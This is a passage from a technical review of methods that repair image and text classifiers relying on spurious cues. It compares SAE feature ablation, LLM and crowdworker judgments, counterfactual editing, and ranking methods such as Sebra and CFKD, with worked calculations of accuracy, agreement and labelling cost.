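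After these adjustments, agreement between the judge and the human labels was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, measured by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each called half of the features gender-related, p_e would be 0.5, and a kappa of 0.44 would mean they agreed on 72% of features. On a list of 67, they would disagree on about 19. Agreement on new features may be lower, since the 60 examples guided the changes to the prompt.

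The judge's most common mistake was to give a score of 0 to a feature that was related to the concept. In a repair, this mistake removes a useful feature if the judge was asked whether the feature relates to the profession, but leaves part of the gender cue in place if it was asked whether the feature relates to gender.

The gender probe avoids these errors but needs labels of the cue. It also needs examples in which gender does not predict profession, because on male professors and female nurses alone it would learn the same thing as the profession classifier. Karvonen and colleagues list 4,000 training examples for their probes. A developer with 4,000 balanced biographies could label their professions and train on them directly, which is how the oracle gets its score of 1. The benchmark can still be used to rank SAEs, but a good score from the gender probe is not evidence that SAEs reduce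 the need for labels. A fairer version would train the probe on men and women in other professions, which needs gender labels but no biographies of male nurses.

The two methods rank SAEs similarly. Scores with and without the judge's filter correlated at 0.81, and Karvonen and colleagues describe the gender probe as a fast and good proxy for the original method. However, two methods can rank SAEs similarly even if they choose different features or one consistently gives worse repairs.

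The same ablation procedure can remove either gender or profession from the same biographies, depending on the labels or on which concept a person names. The biased Gemma-2-2B classifier relied mostly on profession, so Karvonen and colleagues reversed the roles and ablated profession features to improve gender classification. With the best SAE, gender accuracy rose from 64% to 83% and profession accuracy fell from 86% to 65%.

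Karvonen and colleagues also needed much less one-off training of SAEs. A single TopK SAE, a newer type that keeps only a fixed number of the most active features, raised profession accuracy in Pythia from 59% to 90%. The original method used 16 SAEs and reached 88%. Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs on 200 million tokens of text, compared with about 2 billion for each of the originals.

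### Cue labels in later SAE papers

General-purpose SAEs often lack features for rare concepts. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) addressed this by fine-tuning SAEs on text from the relevant domain. For the profession task, they started from five biographies, retrieved 8 million tokens of similar text from The Pile, and fine-tuned every SAE on that text.

Instead of asking anyone to judge the features, they ranked the features by their effect on gender accuracy on the balanced set, tried ablating between 1 and 200, and kept the number that gave the best profession accuracy on a development set. The development set can guide that choice only if it contains some male nurses or female professors, because ablating gender features can hardly improve accuracy on data where gender predicts profession perfectly. The repair therefore used labels both to choose features and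 to decide how many to ablate.

Before retraining, the specialised SAEs reached 90.2% accuracy and 88.5% on the worst group, compared with 88.5% and 76.0% for ordinary ones. The figures for ordinary SAEs match those Marks and colleagues reported for human judgment, so the comparison is probably between features chosen with labels and features people chose without them. The specialised SAEs' 88.5% on the worst group is also doubtful, because with groups of equal size, the same classifier's profession and gender accuracies imply an average of 86.8% on female professors and male nurses, and the worst group cannot be above that. After retraining, the specialised SAEs led by only 0.3 points on average and 0.5 on the worst group.

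In a second experiment, Muhamed and colleagues cut the ordinary SAEs from 32,768 features to 4,096. Worst-group accuracy after ablation and retraining was only 57.1%, but it rose to 88.5% when they fine-tuned the smaller SAEs on the retrieved text before ablation. No inspection method, whether it relies on a person or on labels, can select part of the cue if the SAE has no separate feature for it.

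Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combined eight SAEs and chose the 20 features with the largest effect on a probe trained to predict gender. They tested two ways of combining SAEs, as well as a single larger SAE, on four pairs of professions. The benchmark scores ranged from 0.003 to 0.066. On the Pythia classifier in the worked example, a score of 0.066 would be a gain of about two percentage points.

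These scores are far below the 0.86 from human judgment, but the gap can't be attributed to labels alone, because Gadgil and colleagues ablated 20 features at one layer, while Marks and colleagues ablated 55 across the model. Still, the low scores show that cue labels cannot guarantee a repair. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that SAEs trained from different starting points together learned more than 20 similar gender features, so ablating 20 left others active. A person inspecting the same ensemble would have to read all the near-duplicates.

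### CircuitLasso

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, automated the ranking but left the judging to people. Their method, CircuitLasso, averages each SAE feature at one layer over the words of a biography and fits a sparse linear classifier by minimising

prediction loss(y, w · z) + λ‖w‖₁

Here y is the profession, z is the list of averaged features and w is the list of their weights. The penalty pushes most of the weights towards zero. A person then interprets the features with the largest weights and marks those associated with gender. Yin and colleagues set these features to zero and either keep the classifier or retrain it.

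On Pythia-70M, CircuitLasso took 36.5 seconds and SHIFT took 257.6. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, they took 107.4 and 908.4 seconds. These times exclude manual interpretation. CircuitLasso selected 41 features on Pythia and SHIFT selected 49. If a person spends a minute reading each selected feature, having eight fewer to read saves eight minutes, which is more than the under four minutes saved by the faster computation.

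The comparison covers SHIFT, concept bottleneck probing and a sparse probe on SAE features. It leaves out word deletion, which had matched SHIFT on this task in early 2025, and any method that uses a few group labels. Running DFR on a few dozen balanced biographies would have shown how many labels the feature judgments replace.

These are the worst-group accuracies in Yin and colleagues, after retraining for SHIFT and CircuitLasso:

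| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck probing | 67.7% | 86.8% | 91.5% |
| SHIFT | 89.0% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso | 88.7% | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| Oracle | 91.4% | 91.7% | 90.5% |

SHIFT's lead over concept bottleneck probing narrowed from the smallest model to the middle one, and on the largest model SHIFT fell slightly behind. So on this task, the advantage of reading features disappears as the model gets larger.

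The next table shows how each group of researchers chose the features to ablate.

| Work | What chose the features | Cue labels used to choose | Human feature judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Researchers | None | 67 and 46 |
| Karvonen and colleagues, judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | 60, to adjust the prompt |
| Karvonen and colleagues, probe | Effect on a gender probe | Yes, 4,000 examples | None |
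| Muhamed and colleagues | Effect on gender accuracy | Yes, on the balanced set | None |
| Gadgil and colleagues | Effect on a gender probe | Yes | None |
| Yin and colleagues | Researchers | None | 41, 55 and 59 features selected |

### How many errors a repair can tolerate

A kappa of 0.44 does not show how much damage the judge's errors do. Alavi works this out for the validator in PEEL, which decides whether an edited training image still shows the right class. For each type of edit, such as replacing the background, PEEL measures how much the accepted edits change the classifier's output, compared with edits that should not matter, such as a slight change of colour. If a type has a clearly larger effect, PEEL audits 50 of its accepted edits, retrains on edited images, and repeats this until it finds nothing new.

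A false accept is an accepted edit that changed the class but kept the old label, such as a landbird still labelled "waterbird". Alavi proves that, in a simplified linear model, the classifier gets every group right as long as the share of false accepts in the edited training data is below

δ* = (p − σ(R))/(2p − 1)

Here p is the probability that the intended property agrees with the label in training. A cue is covered if the edits randomise it. R is the sum of the strengths of the uncovered cues, where a cue that agrees with the label with probability ρ has strength ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)). The logistic function σ(R) = 1/(1 + e^(−R)) converts R back into a probability.

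If p = 0.95 and one cue with ρ = 0.9 is uncovered, then σ(R) = 0.9 and the tolerance is 0.05/0.90, or about 5.6%. At that rate, false accepts lower the agreement between the intended property and the label from 95% to 90%, so the intended property is no more reliable than the cue. If every cue is covered instead, then R = 0, σ(R) = 0.5, and the tolerance is 0.45/0.90 = 50%.

The tolerance for validator mistakes shrinks quickly as more cues go uncovered. With two uncovered cues at ρ = 0.8, it is about 1%. With two at ρ = 0.9, σ(R) is 0.988, which is higher than p, so the classifier fails on some group even if the validator never makes a mistake.

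The theorem assumes equally common classes, properties that are independent of one another once the label is known, and false accepts that occur at random. It also assumes unlimited training data and an edit to every training image. Unequal classes lower the tolerance for false accepts. Alavi discovered this in an experiment that added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second cue. With only the background covered, the original formula predicted a tolerance of 10%, but 5% false accepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. A correction for unequal classes, made after this result, lowers the predicted tolerance to 3%.

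In another version of the theory, the intended property and the uncovered cues match the label perfectly and the classifier fits every training example. A single false accept can then make the classifier ignore the intended property altogether. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, this happened after 873 training steps, but regularisation prevented it. In a deep network trained on photographs of cats and dogs with four artificial cues, accuracy fell gradually as false accepts increased.

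The theorem concerns edited training data, so it applies to feature ablation only by analogy. A false accept trains the classifier on a wrong label, whereas wrongly ablating a useful feature only removes information. The 5.6% also does not apply to a judge's error rate, because it is a share of training images and the error rate is measured over features.

The interaction between the two kinds of error may carry over. In the same linear model, the classifier gets the worst group right only if the evidence from the intended property outweighs that from the remaining cues. On the log-odds scale used for R, p = 0.95 gives 2.94 and a cue with ρ = 0.9 gives 2.20. If a judge left that cue in place, the repair could lose only about a quarter of the evidence for the intended property before the worst group failed. It could lose much more if the judge removed the whole cue. A judge that often misses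 parts of the cue can therefore remove fewer useful features by mistake before the worst group fails.

### A library of edits and generated edits

Alavi also tested a version of PEEL that looks for cues by itself. A vision-language model captions images that the classifier gets wrong or barely right. Comparing these captions with captions of images the classifier is confident about suggests possible cues, such as "a seaside setting". A language model discards suggestions about the object itself and matches the rest to an edit.

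The edit comes either from the library of the benchmarks' own operations or from an image generator. The library can swap the background, add or remove the watermark, and swap a second object in the scene. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds with watermark | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 74.1% | 66.5% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 85.6% | 80.5% | 87.6% |
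| DFR | 92.2% | 89.6% | 86.9% | 89.9% |
| PEEL, edits from library | 93.5% | 98.0% | 94.1% | No library |
| PEEL, generated edits | 80.0% | 78.9% | 72.0% | 42.8% |

PEEL scores 13 to 22 points lower with generated edits than with the library. With generated edits, it does worse than both group-label methods on all four datasets. On the harder of two tests with pictures of dogs, PEEL scored 46.5%, higher than group DRO (40.2%) and DFR (44.1%).

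The library should count as supervision. Its background swap needs a mask for every bird and a collection of scenes already sorted into land and water, and its short list of operations gives the language model information about which kinds of cue are likely. Alavi describes this experiment as a test of choosing among known edits, not of discovering new ones. DFR used about 1,200 background labels on Waterbirds. Which input takes less human work depends mainly on whether someone has already made the masks.

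### Errors by the validator and the audit

Alavi could check the automatic validator against ground truth because bird masks were available. In a pilot comparing image editors on 200 images per dataset, one editor redrew the whole picture. Among its edits that the validator accepted, the bird or car had changed in 38.5% of cases on Waterbirds with a watermark, 63.7% on Waterbirds and 81.4% on UrbanCars. The validator was supposed to reject edits that changed the object, though some of these may have left the class intact, because the check compared pixels.

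A second model, acting as auditor, flagged only 9%, 14% and 16% of the same accepted edits. A revised auditor caught about half of the edits that redrew the object. Changing the editor solved the problem. When the editor left the original object untouched, accepted edits almost never damaged it.

The validator also had to confirm that the requested edit had happened, and wrong confirmations then became common. Only 14% to 43% of accepted edits changed the true background, although some were never meant to. In one run on CelebA, the auditor instead wrongly rejected the edit that changed a person's sex, because it judged that too many of the edits had altered hair colour or identity. It kept an edit about beards and an irrelevant one about sports stadiums.

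Accurate audits can be very valuable. On Waterbirds with a watermark, one candidate edit replaced the bird with one of the other class. The audit rejected this edit, and PEEL reached 98.2% worst-group accuracy with a hand-written list of edits, compared with 85.6% without the audit. However, the audit used ground truth from the composited images. Alavi writes that no human audit was possible and that a second model stood in where ground truth was missing. PEEL's formal guarantee, however, assumes that the audit labels contain no errors.

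In practice, somebody would have to supply those labels. If a person checks 50 edits and finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 5.8%, just above the tolerance of 5.6% in the first example. Getting the limit below 5.6% takes 53 edits without an error, and getting it below the 1% tolerance for two uncovered cues takes about 300. An audit of this size for each type of edit could easily require more human judgments than the 67 in SHIFT. The computing is a small burden by comparison, since a complete run with the library takes about half an hour or less on one graphics processor.

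### How many people a panel of models can replace

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested whether using several language models as judges catches the errors of a single model. They used 32 models on three tasks about the relationship between sentences. Each task had 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. A fourth test used a different set of 32 models and online comments that people had rated as toxic or not.

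Their main measure asks how many randomly chosen people would reproduce the distribution of human labels as well as the panel does:

ν = J/E

E is the average squared distance between the label frequencies of the panel of 32 models and the human ones. J is the expected squared distance for one randomly chosen person, and for m independent people it is J/m. On the first task, J is about 0.454 and E is 0.197, so the panel matches the human frequencies about as closely as 2.3 independent people would.

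| Task | Matching human label frequencies | Right or wrong answers only | Variety of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.30 | 1.97 | 4.24 |
| SNLI | 3.75 | 2.23 | 6.46 |
| αNLI | 3.44 | 2.00 | 6.50 |
| Toxic comments | 1.49 | 1.68 | 2.84 |

The last column measures how many different directions the models' errors take. Its numbers are higher, but varied errors do not necessarily cancel out, so it is less useful for predicting how accurate the panel's combined answer will be.

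The panel is worth so few people because the models tend to make the same mistakes. If ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors, averaging m judges leaves this share of a typical judge's error variance:

1/m + (1 − 1/m)ρ

On the first task, ρ is about 0.42. Averaging 32 judges cuts the variance to 44% of its original value, and adding more judges of the same kind could not cut it below 42%. Li and colleagues estimate that an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only 2.4 people on that task and at most 4.0 on the other two sentence tasks.

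None of these tasks involves judging features or edited images, so the exact numbers may not apply to SHIFT or PEEL. The shared errors are a good reason not to treat a second model's approval as an independent check, particularly since PEEL's auditor missed most of the altered birds. Choosing the models carefully helps a little. Li and colleagues used the human labels to find models whose errors were less similar, then put them in place of one or two of the most accurate models in panels of five or seven. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and the variety measure rose by 25% to 56%.

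## Paying crowdworkers to judge neurons on ImageNet

Human judges may avoid errors that language models share, but they cost money. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022) paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to judge neurons in a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training images each. This inspection was much larger than the one in SHIFT, and the paper gives enough detail to work out the price and duration of each judgment. Nobody had built a cue into the images, so these workers, unlike the SHIFT judges, did not know in advance which cue to look for.

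### From neurons to a ranking of images

Moayeri and colleagues used an adversarially trained network, which learns from images altered slightly to cause mistakes. This training tends to produce neurons that respond to things people can recognise. The last hidden layer has 2,048 neurons, or about two million pairs of a class and a neuron. To shorten the list, they used a measure from *Salient ImageNet*, by Singla and Feizi (2021):

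importance of neuron i for class c = w_ci · r̄_i(c)

Here r̄_i(c) is the neuron's average activity on images that the network assigns to class c, and w_ci is the weight connecting the neuron to the score for that class. A neuron with an average activity of 2 and a weight of 0.3 adds 0.6 to the score on average. Moayeri and colleagues kept the five most important neurons for each class.

For each pair, each worker saw the five images that activated the neuron most, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and altered copies that exaggerated whatever the neuron responded to. The worker also saw a definition of the class and three ordinary photographs of it. The worker then decided whether the highlighted region was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, and wrote a reason. If most workers chose a separate object or the background, the pair counted as spurious.

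The same neuron can be spurious for one class and not for another. For example, one neuron responds to flowers, which are the object itself in the daisy class but only background in the monarch butterfly class.

The final step ranks each class's images by how strongly they show its spurious cues. For an image x in class c, the score is

spuriosity(x) = (1/|S(c)|) Σ (rᵢ(x) − μ_ic)/σ_ic

The sum runs over S(c), the neurons judged spurious for class c. rᵢ(x) is the activity of neuron i on image x, and μ_ic and σ_ic are the mean and standard deviation of that activity within the class. For example, if a class has two spurious neurons, an image that is one standard deviation above the mean on the first and two above on the second scores 1.5. High-scoring otter images show water, and low-scoring ones show otters on land. The network computes all the scores, so nobody has to label an image.

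### Retraining on the lowest-ranked images

Moayeri and colleagues measured bias using the spurious gap, the difference in accuracy between the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images of each class. They computed it for the 357 classes with at least one spurious neuron. All 89 pretrained models they tested were 10 to 30 points less accurate on the low-ranked images.

Their repair resembles deep feature reweighting but uses the ranking instead of group labels. They fine-tuned only the last layer, using the 100 lowest-ranked training images from each of the 357 classes. In five networks, this reduced the gap by 10 to 20 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Fine-tuning on 100 random images per class did not close the gap. Using misclassified images, as JTT does, narrowed the gap only slightly and lowered overall accuracy substantially.

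Moayeri and colleagues used the same neurons to choose the training images and to define the gap, and they stopped tuning once the gap fell below five points. The result therefore shows that the classifiers became less sensitive to whatever those neurons detect, but not how accuracy changed on groups that a person had labelled. They also applied the inspection to Waterbirds, where they found neurons for the background, and to hair colour in CelebA, where they found an association with skin colour that the benchmark does not list. But they measured the repair only on ImageNet, so there is no worst-group accuracy to compare with DFR's.

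The cue also lowers accuracy in some classes, which the average gap doesn't show. For car wheels, accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the high-ranked images, which often show most of a car, than on the low-ranked ones. The gap was negative in 15.7% of the classes, and fine-tuning on low-ranked images probably helps little in those classes.

Unlike SHIFT, the repair needs minority examples. If every otter in the training set were in water, the 100 lowest-ranked otters would be too.

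### The price of a judgment

Moayeri and colleagues paid for judgments on 3,840 pairs, covering 768 classes. They report that 137 workers completed an average of 140.15 tasks each, or about 19,200 in total, which is five per pair. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022), which first reported the study, confirms that five workers judged each pair. Workers earned $0.10 a task, which averaged $8 an hour.

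| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 3,840 × 5 | 19,200 |
| Total pay | 19,200 × $0.10 | $1,920 |
| Total time | $1,920 ÷ $8 | 240 hours |
| Time per judgment | 240 hours ÷ 19,200 | 45 seconds |
| Pay per spurious pair found | $1,920 ÷ 468 | $4.10 |

The last figure is high relative to the price of one judgment because spurious pairs were uncommon. Workers had to judge about eight pairs, at 50 cents each, to find a spurious one. At 45 seconds per judgment, one person would need 50 minutes to judge the 67 features in SHIFT, although reading text probably takes longer than looking at pictures.

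The repair also used judgments on the other 232 classes, which Singla and Feizi had collected earlier. They too paid $0.10 a task and assigned five workers to each of 1,160 pairs, which would add $580 and bring the total to $2,500 and about 312 hours. (They report 205 workers averaging 5.66 tasks, which comes to only one task per pair, so that average probably counts something else.)

A single expert can work much faster. Moayeri and colleagues estimate 30 to 40 seconds per class with a suitable interface, compared with almost 19 minutes of paid time per class in the crowd study. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022), one machine learning researcher inspected ten features for every ImageNet class in 13 hours, or about 45 seconds per class, and marked 337 features as spurious. A second person checked those and kept 322.

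| | Crowdworkers, 768 classes | One researcher, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Units inspected | 3,840 | 10,000 |
| Hours | 240 | 13 |
| Spurious units found | 468 | 322 |
| Minutes per spurious unit | 31 | 2.4 |

The researcher's hours exclude the second person's check. Even at $50 an hour, 13 hours would cost only $650. The two studies had different standards, since Neuhaus and colleagues wanted cues strong enough to trigger the class without the object. But most of the difference in time probably comes from using one judge instead of five and not asking for written reasons. This saves time, but the second person reviewed only the features marked as spurious and so could not catch any that the researcher had missed.

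### Labelling the same cues image by image

The alternative is to ask people whether each image shows the cue. Suppose that this takes five seconds per image and workers again earn $8 an hour. Checking all 1,300 images of the relevant class for each of the 468 cues takes 608,400 labels:

| Labelling plan | Labels | Hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image, one worker | 608,400 | 845 | $6,760 |
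| Every image, five workers | 3,042,000 | 4,225 | $33,800 |
| Until 100 images per class lack the cue, one worker | 132,000 | 183 | $1,467 |

The first plan costs 3.5 times as much as inspecting the neurons, and the second about 18 times as much. At two seconds per label, the first plan would take 338 hours, still longer than the inspection.

But the repair needs only 100 images per class. The last row assumes that one image in five lacks the cue, so a worker finds 100 after checking about 500. The 468 pairs belong to about 264 classes, and the estimate assumes that one question covers all the cues in a class. Under these assumptions, labelling is slightly cheaper than inspection, and it stays cheaper if more than about 15% of a class's images lack the cue. If fewer than about 8% lack it, the class has fewer than 100 such images, so some of the 100 lowest-ranked images must show the cue.

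Labelling every image is also a poor baseline because a well-chosen sample can require far fewer labels. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a description such as "lizard" matches a neuron's activity. It estimates that labelling a whole dataset for one description, with three workers per image, would cost about $600. Choosing the most informative images and combining the ratings more carefully reduced that cost about 150-fold. A researcher looking for images without a cue could save labels in a similar way.

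The labelling estimates leave out the work of discovering the cues, whereas the inspection produced hundreds of candidate cues. Once a cue has a name, it may be possible to rank the images without using neurons. Moayeri and colleagues suggest giving a text description of the cue to CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, and sorting the images by its score. The workers' judgments are therefore most valuable when nobody has a list of likely cues.

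### Costs outside the $1,920

The largest omission may be a second paid study, which tested whether a neuron's heatmaps highlighted the same thing in images beyond the five that workers had first seen. Five workers answered questions about each of the 5,000 pairs. At $0.10 a task, this would add $2,500, but each task involved 15 heatmaps, so the actual cost may have been higher. Singla and colleagues report that the heatmaps were consistent for 96.5% of the pairs judged to be part of the object but only 86.8% of the spurious pairs, which the ranking uses. The study checked the 20% of each class's images that activated the neuron most, whereas the repair trains on images from the other end of the ranking.

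The instructions also had to be revised. In the first trials, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because a dog is still recognisable without visible limbs. The researchers changed the question to whether the attribute was part of the object. They do not report what these trials or the interface design cost. They admitted only experienced workers with high approval ratings, rejected short or generic reasons, and offered a bonus for detailed ones, so $0.10 is the minimum price of an accepted judgment.

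Even answers to the revised question do not determine which features a classifier should use. A flame is not part of a matchstick, but it is good evidence of one when the stick is mostly out of view. Singla and colleagues warn that removing every spurious feature could have unintended consequences.

The adversarially trained network only has to be trained once, and other repairs can reuse it. Moayeri and colleagues downloaded an existing one and, for Waterbirds and CelebA, fitted only a new last layer, which takes minutes. The judgments can also be reused, because they describe this one network and the resulting rankings can be used to repair others, whereas SHIFT needs new judgments for every classifier. Reuse works only if other models rely on the same cues, and there is some evidence that they do. The sizes of the gaps in different classes had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs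 of the 89 models.

### When workers disagree

Five workers judged one of the most important neurons for the Alpine ibex class, a wild goat. Three thought the heatmaps highlighted the mountain behind the animal, and two thought they highlighted the animal. This pair of class and neuron counted as spurious, just as it would have after a unanimous vote. The workers' confidence ratings did not affect the decision.

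Oikarinen and colleagues measured how often individual workers are wrong. Nine workers on the same marketplace labelled each of 300 images for unambiguous concepts such as "lizard", and about 13% of the ratings were incorrect. If five workers each made independent errors at that rate, the majority would be wrong about 1.8% of the time. Because most pairs are not spurious, even this low rate would wrongly mark about 60 of them as spurious, or 13% of the 468. With one worker per pair, more than half of the pairs marked as spurious would be mistakes.

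The real error rate could be higher, since interpreting a neuron is harder than spotting a lizard. The five workers also saw the same heatmaps, so a misleading heatmap can lead all of them to the wrong answer.

### Cues that the top five neurons miss

Singla and Feizi found more spurious neurons in fourth and fifth place than higher up, which suggests that inspecting only five per class misses some. They also warn that heatmaps may not reveal a cue such as gender or race, which has no particular location in the image.

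Neuhaus and colleagues give an example of a missed cue. In ImageNet, 15% of the hummingbird photos show a bird feeder and another 15% show part of one. The five most important neurons for the class responded to similar sets of images, and none of them revealed the feeder.

Neuhaus and colleagues found it by using combinations of neurons. They multiply each neuron's activity by its weight for the class and compute the principal components of the results. The class score is then a constant plus a contribution αₗ(x) from each component l. Their repair, SpuFix, removes the positive contributions of the components that a person marked as spurious:

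new score = old score − Σ max(αₗ(x), 0)

If a photograph of an empty feeder has a hummingbird score of 9 and the feeder component contributes 5, subtracting that contribution leaves a score of 4. This is close to ablation in SHIFT and needs no retraining or image labels.

To test the repair, they collected photographs that showed a cue without the object and measured how often real images of the class outscored them. The repair raised this rate from 63.0% to 76.3% in the inspected network and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points. In the strongest model tested, to which they had to transfer the components, the rate rose only from 91.9% to 92.5%. They had used the same components to find the test photographs, so the test favours cues the method can already detect.

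### Sebra: ranking images without inspection

Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025) object in *Sebra* that spuriosity rankings require human supervision and depend on neurons that people can interpret. They add that a cue such as the background combines sky, terrain and lighting. Different neurons may detect these parts, so a ranking based on a few neurons captures only some of the cue.

Sebra ranks images by the order in which a network learns them, on the assumption that images with more spurious cues are easier to learn. Suppose cows usually appear on grass in daylight and camels in the desert at night. The network first tells the animals apart by the ground. Sebra then removes the images the network has learned, so the network has to use the lighting next, and finally the animals themselves.

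An image leaves training and receives its rank when the predicted probability of its correct class, p, passes a threshold. Until then, its loss has the weight

u = p^(1/β)

With β = 1.25, the value used for UrbanCars, an image with p = 0.7 has a weight of 0.75 and one with p = 0.1 has a weight of 0.16. Sebra gives easy images more weight so that the network finishes with them first, whereas automatic feature reweighting emphasises images the network gets wrong. Sebra then trains a classifier to give similar internal representations to images of the same class with different ranks, and different representations to those with the same rank.

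Kappiyath and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare the Sebra and spuriosity rankings with an order based on cue labels. Tau is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Sebra scored 0.85 on UrbanCars and 0.69 on a version of CelebA in which the target is smiling and the cues are age and gender. Spuriosity rankings scored 0.40 and 0.38. The reference order places images with only the stronger cue ahead of those with only the weaker one, which may favour a method that ranks by ease of learning.

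The repair also worked. BAR, the third dataset below, contains photographs of six actions, such as climbing, each usually shown in one kind of place. Its test images all show the actions in other kinds of places.

| Method | UrbanCars, worst group | CelebA, worst group | BAR, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 33.2% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| JTT | 33.3% | 38.7% | 68.1% |
| Group DRO | 75.7% | 37.9% | Not tested |
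| Sebra | 73.8% | 65.3% | 75.4% |

Kappiyath and colleagues did not run their repair with the human-supervised ranking, so the results do not show how much of the improvement comes from a better ranking and how much from the training that follows it.

The results table in *Sebra* marks the method as needing no group or cue annotations, but the appendix says its settings for UrbanCars and CelebA were tuned on a small validation set with cue labels. Those are the two datasets on which it beat spuriosity rankings by the widest margins. The settings matter, since the quality of the ranking fell steadily as β increased. For BAR, *Sebra* held out a random fifth of the training images and used no cue labels, so the gain of 7.4 points over plain training is the best evidence that the method can work without them. The two methods' rankings were also closer in quality on BAR. *Sebra* trained one model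 on the images each method ranked least spurious and another on those it ranked most spurious, and the difference in accuracy was 32.3 points for Sebra and 28.9 for spuriosity rankings.

Kappiyath and colleagues replace the workers' judgments with the assumption that easy images contain the spurious cue, and they accept Lin and colleagues' result that some such assumption is unavoidable. The assumption fails when an image is hard for a reason other than lacking the cue. For example, Sebra ranks mislabelled images as the least spurious, so the repair treats them as examples without the cue. A person looking at those images could see that the labels were wrong.

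## Judging generated counterfactual images instead of labelling groups

A person can also judge images that a generator has altered to expose what a classifier relies on. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) describes a repair of this kind. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.) The researchers developed it while studying a classifier of ovarian follicles, the structures that hold immature egg cells. Pathologists distinguish growing follicles from primordial ones by the layers of cells around the egg. The classifier was using something else, which heatmaps did not reveal. The researchers then had a generative model alter images until the classifier changed its answer. The follicles changed size while the cell layers stayed the same, which showed that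 the classifier was relying on size.

Researchers call an image altered in this way a counterfactual. The repair, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), turns counterfactuals into training data:

1. A generator alters a training image until the classifier predicts the other class.
2. A teacher, either a person or another model, compares the two images and decides whether the true class changed.
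3. If it did not, the altered image joins the training set with its original label. If it did, the image is usually of no use and the researchers discard it.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged set.

Suppose a hair-colour classifier relies on sex. The generator makes a blond woman look male, the classifier stops predicting "blond", and the teacher sees that the hair is still blond. The training set gains a picture of a blond man, labelled "blond".

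The teacher never has to name the cue, and the training set needs no minority examples. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that CFKD still worked on two datasets when the cue matched the class in every training image.

### Nine biased classifiers

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four repairs that need group labels, starting each time from the same biased classifier. They used five datasets:

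| Dataset | Class to predict | Spurious cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (synthetic) | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Sex |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour in a tissue image | Hospital |
| Follicles | Growing or primordial | Size |

The first four come in two versions. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class has one value of the cue and 98% of the other class has the opposite value, so there are two minority groups. In the asymmetric version, the cue divides one class evenly and only the other class has a minority group. Each version has 800 training images and 200 validation images, which leaves 8 training and 2 validation examples in each minority group. Follicles has 1,507 images with a naturally occurring correlation, and its smallest group has 93 training images.

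The main measure is average group accuracy, the unweighted mean of the accuracies on the four groups. In a symmetric dataset, a classifier that relies entirely on the cue gets two groups right and two wrong, so it scores 50%.

### Finding the cue's direction from labels

Two of the four repairs are the group-label methods DFR and group DRO. The other two belong to a family called class artifact compensation, or ClArC, and use group labels to find a direction inside the model. One way to estimate it is

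v = cov(a, q) / var(q)

where a is the vector of activations at a chosen layer and q is 1 if the image has the cue and 0 if it does not. For a label with two values, this is simply the average activation with the cue minus the average without it. Researchers compute it within one class so that it does not pick up the difference between classes.

The first method, P-ClArC, comes from *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019). It scales v to unit length and replaces every activation vector with

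a ← (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz

where z is the average for images without the cue. If v = (1, 0) and z = (1, 2), an activation of (4, 5) becomes (1, 5). This is almost the same operation as mean-ablating a feature, except that labels determine the direction and nobody has to interpret it.

RR-ClArC leaves the activations alone and retrains the model with an added penalty:

L = classification loss + λ(∇ₐf(a) · v)²

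The expression in brackets measures how fast the classifier's output f changes as the activations move along v. A large λ pushes the model to ignore that direction.

### Accuracy after each repair

These are the average group accuracies in Delzer and Bender, with true group labels for every method that needs them:

| Setting | Unrepaired | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
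| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
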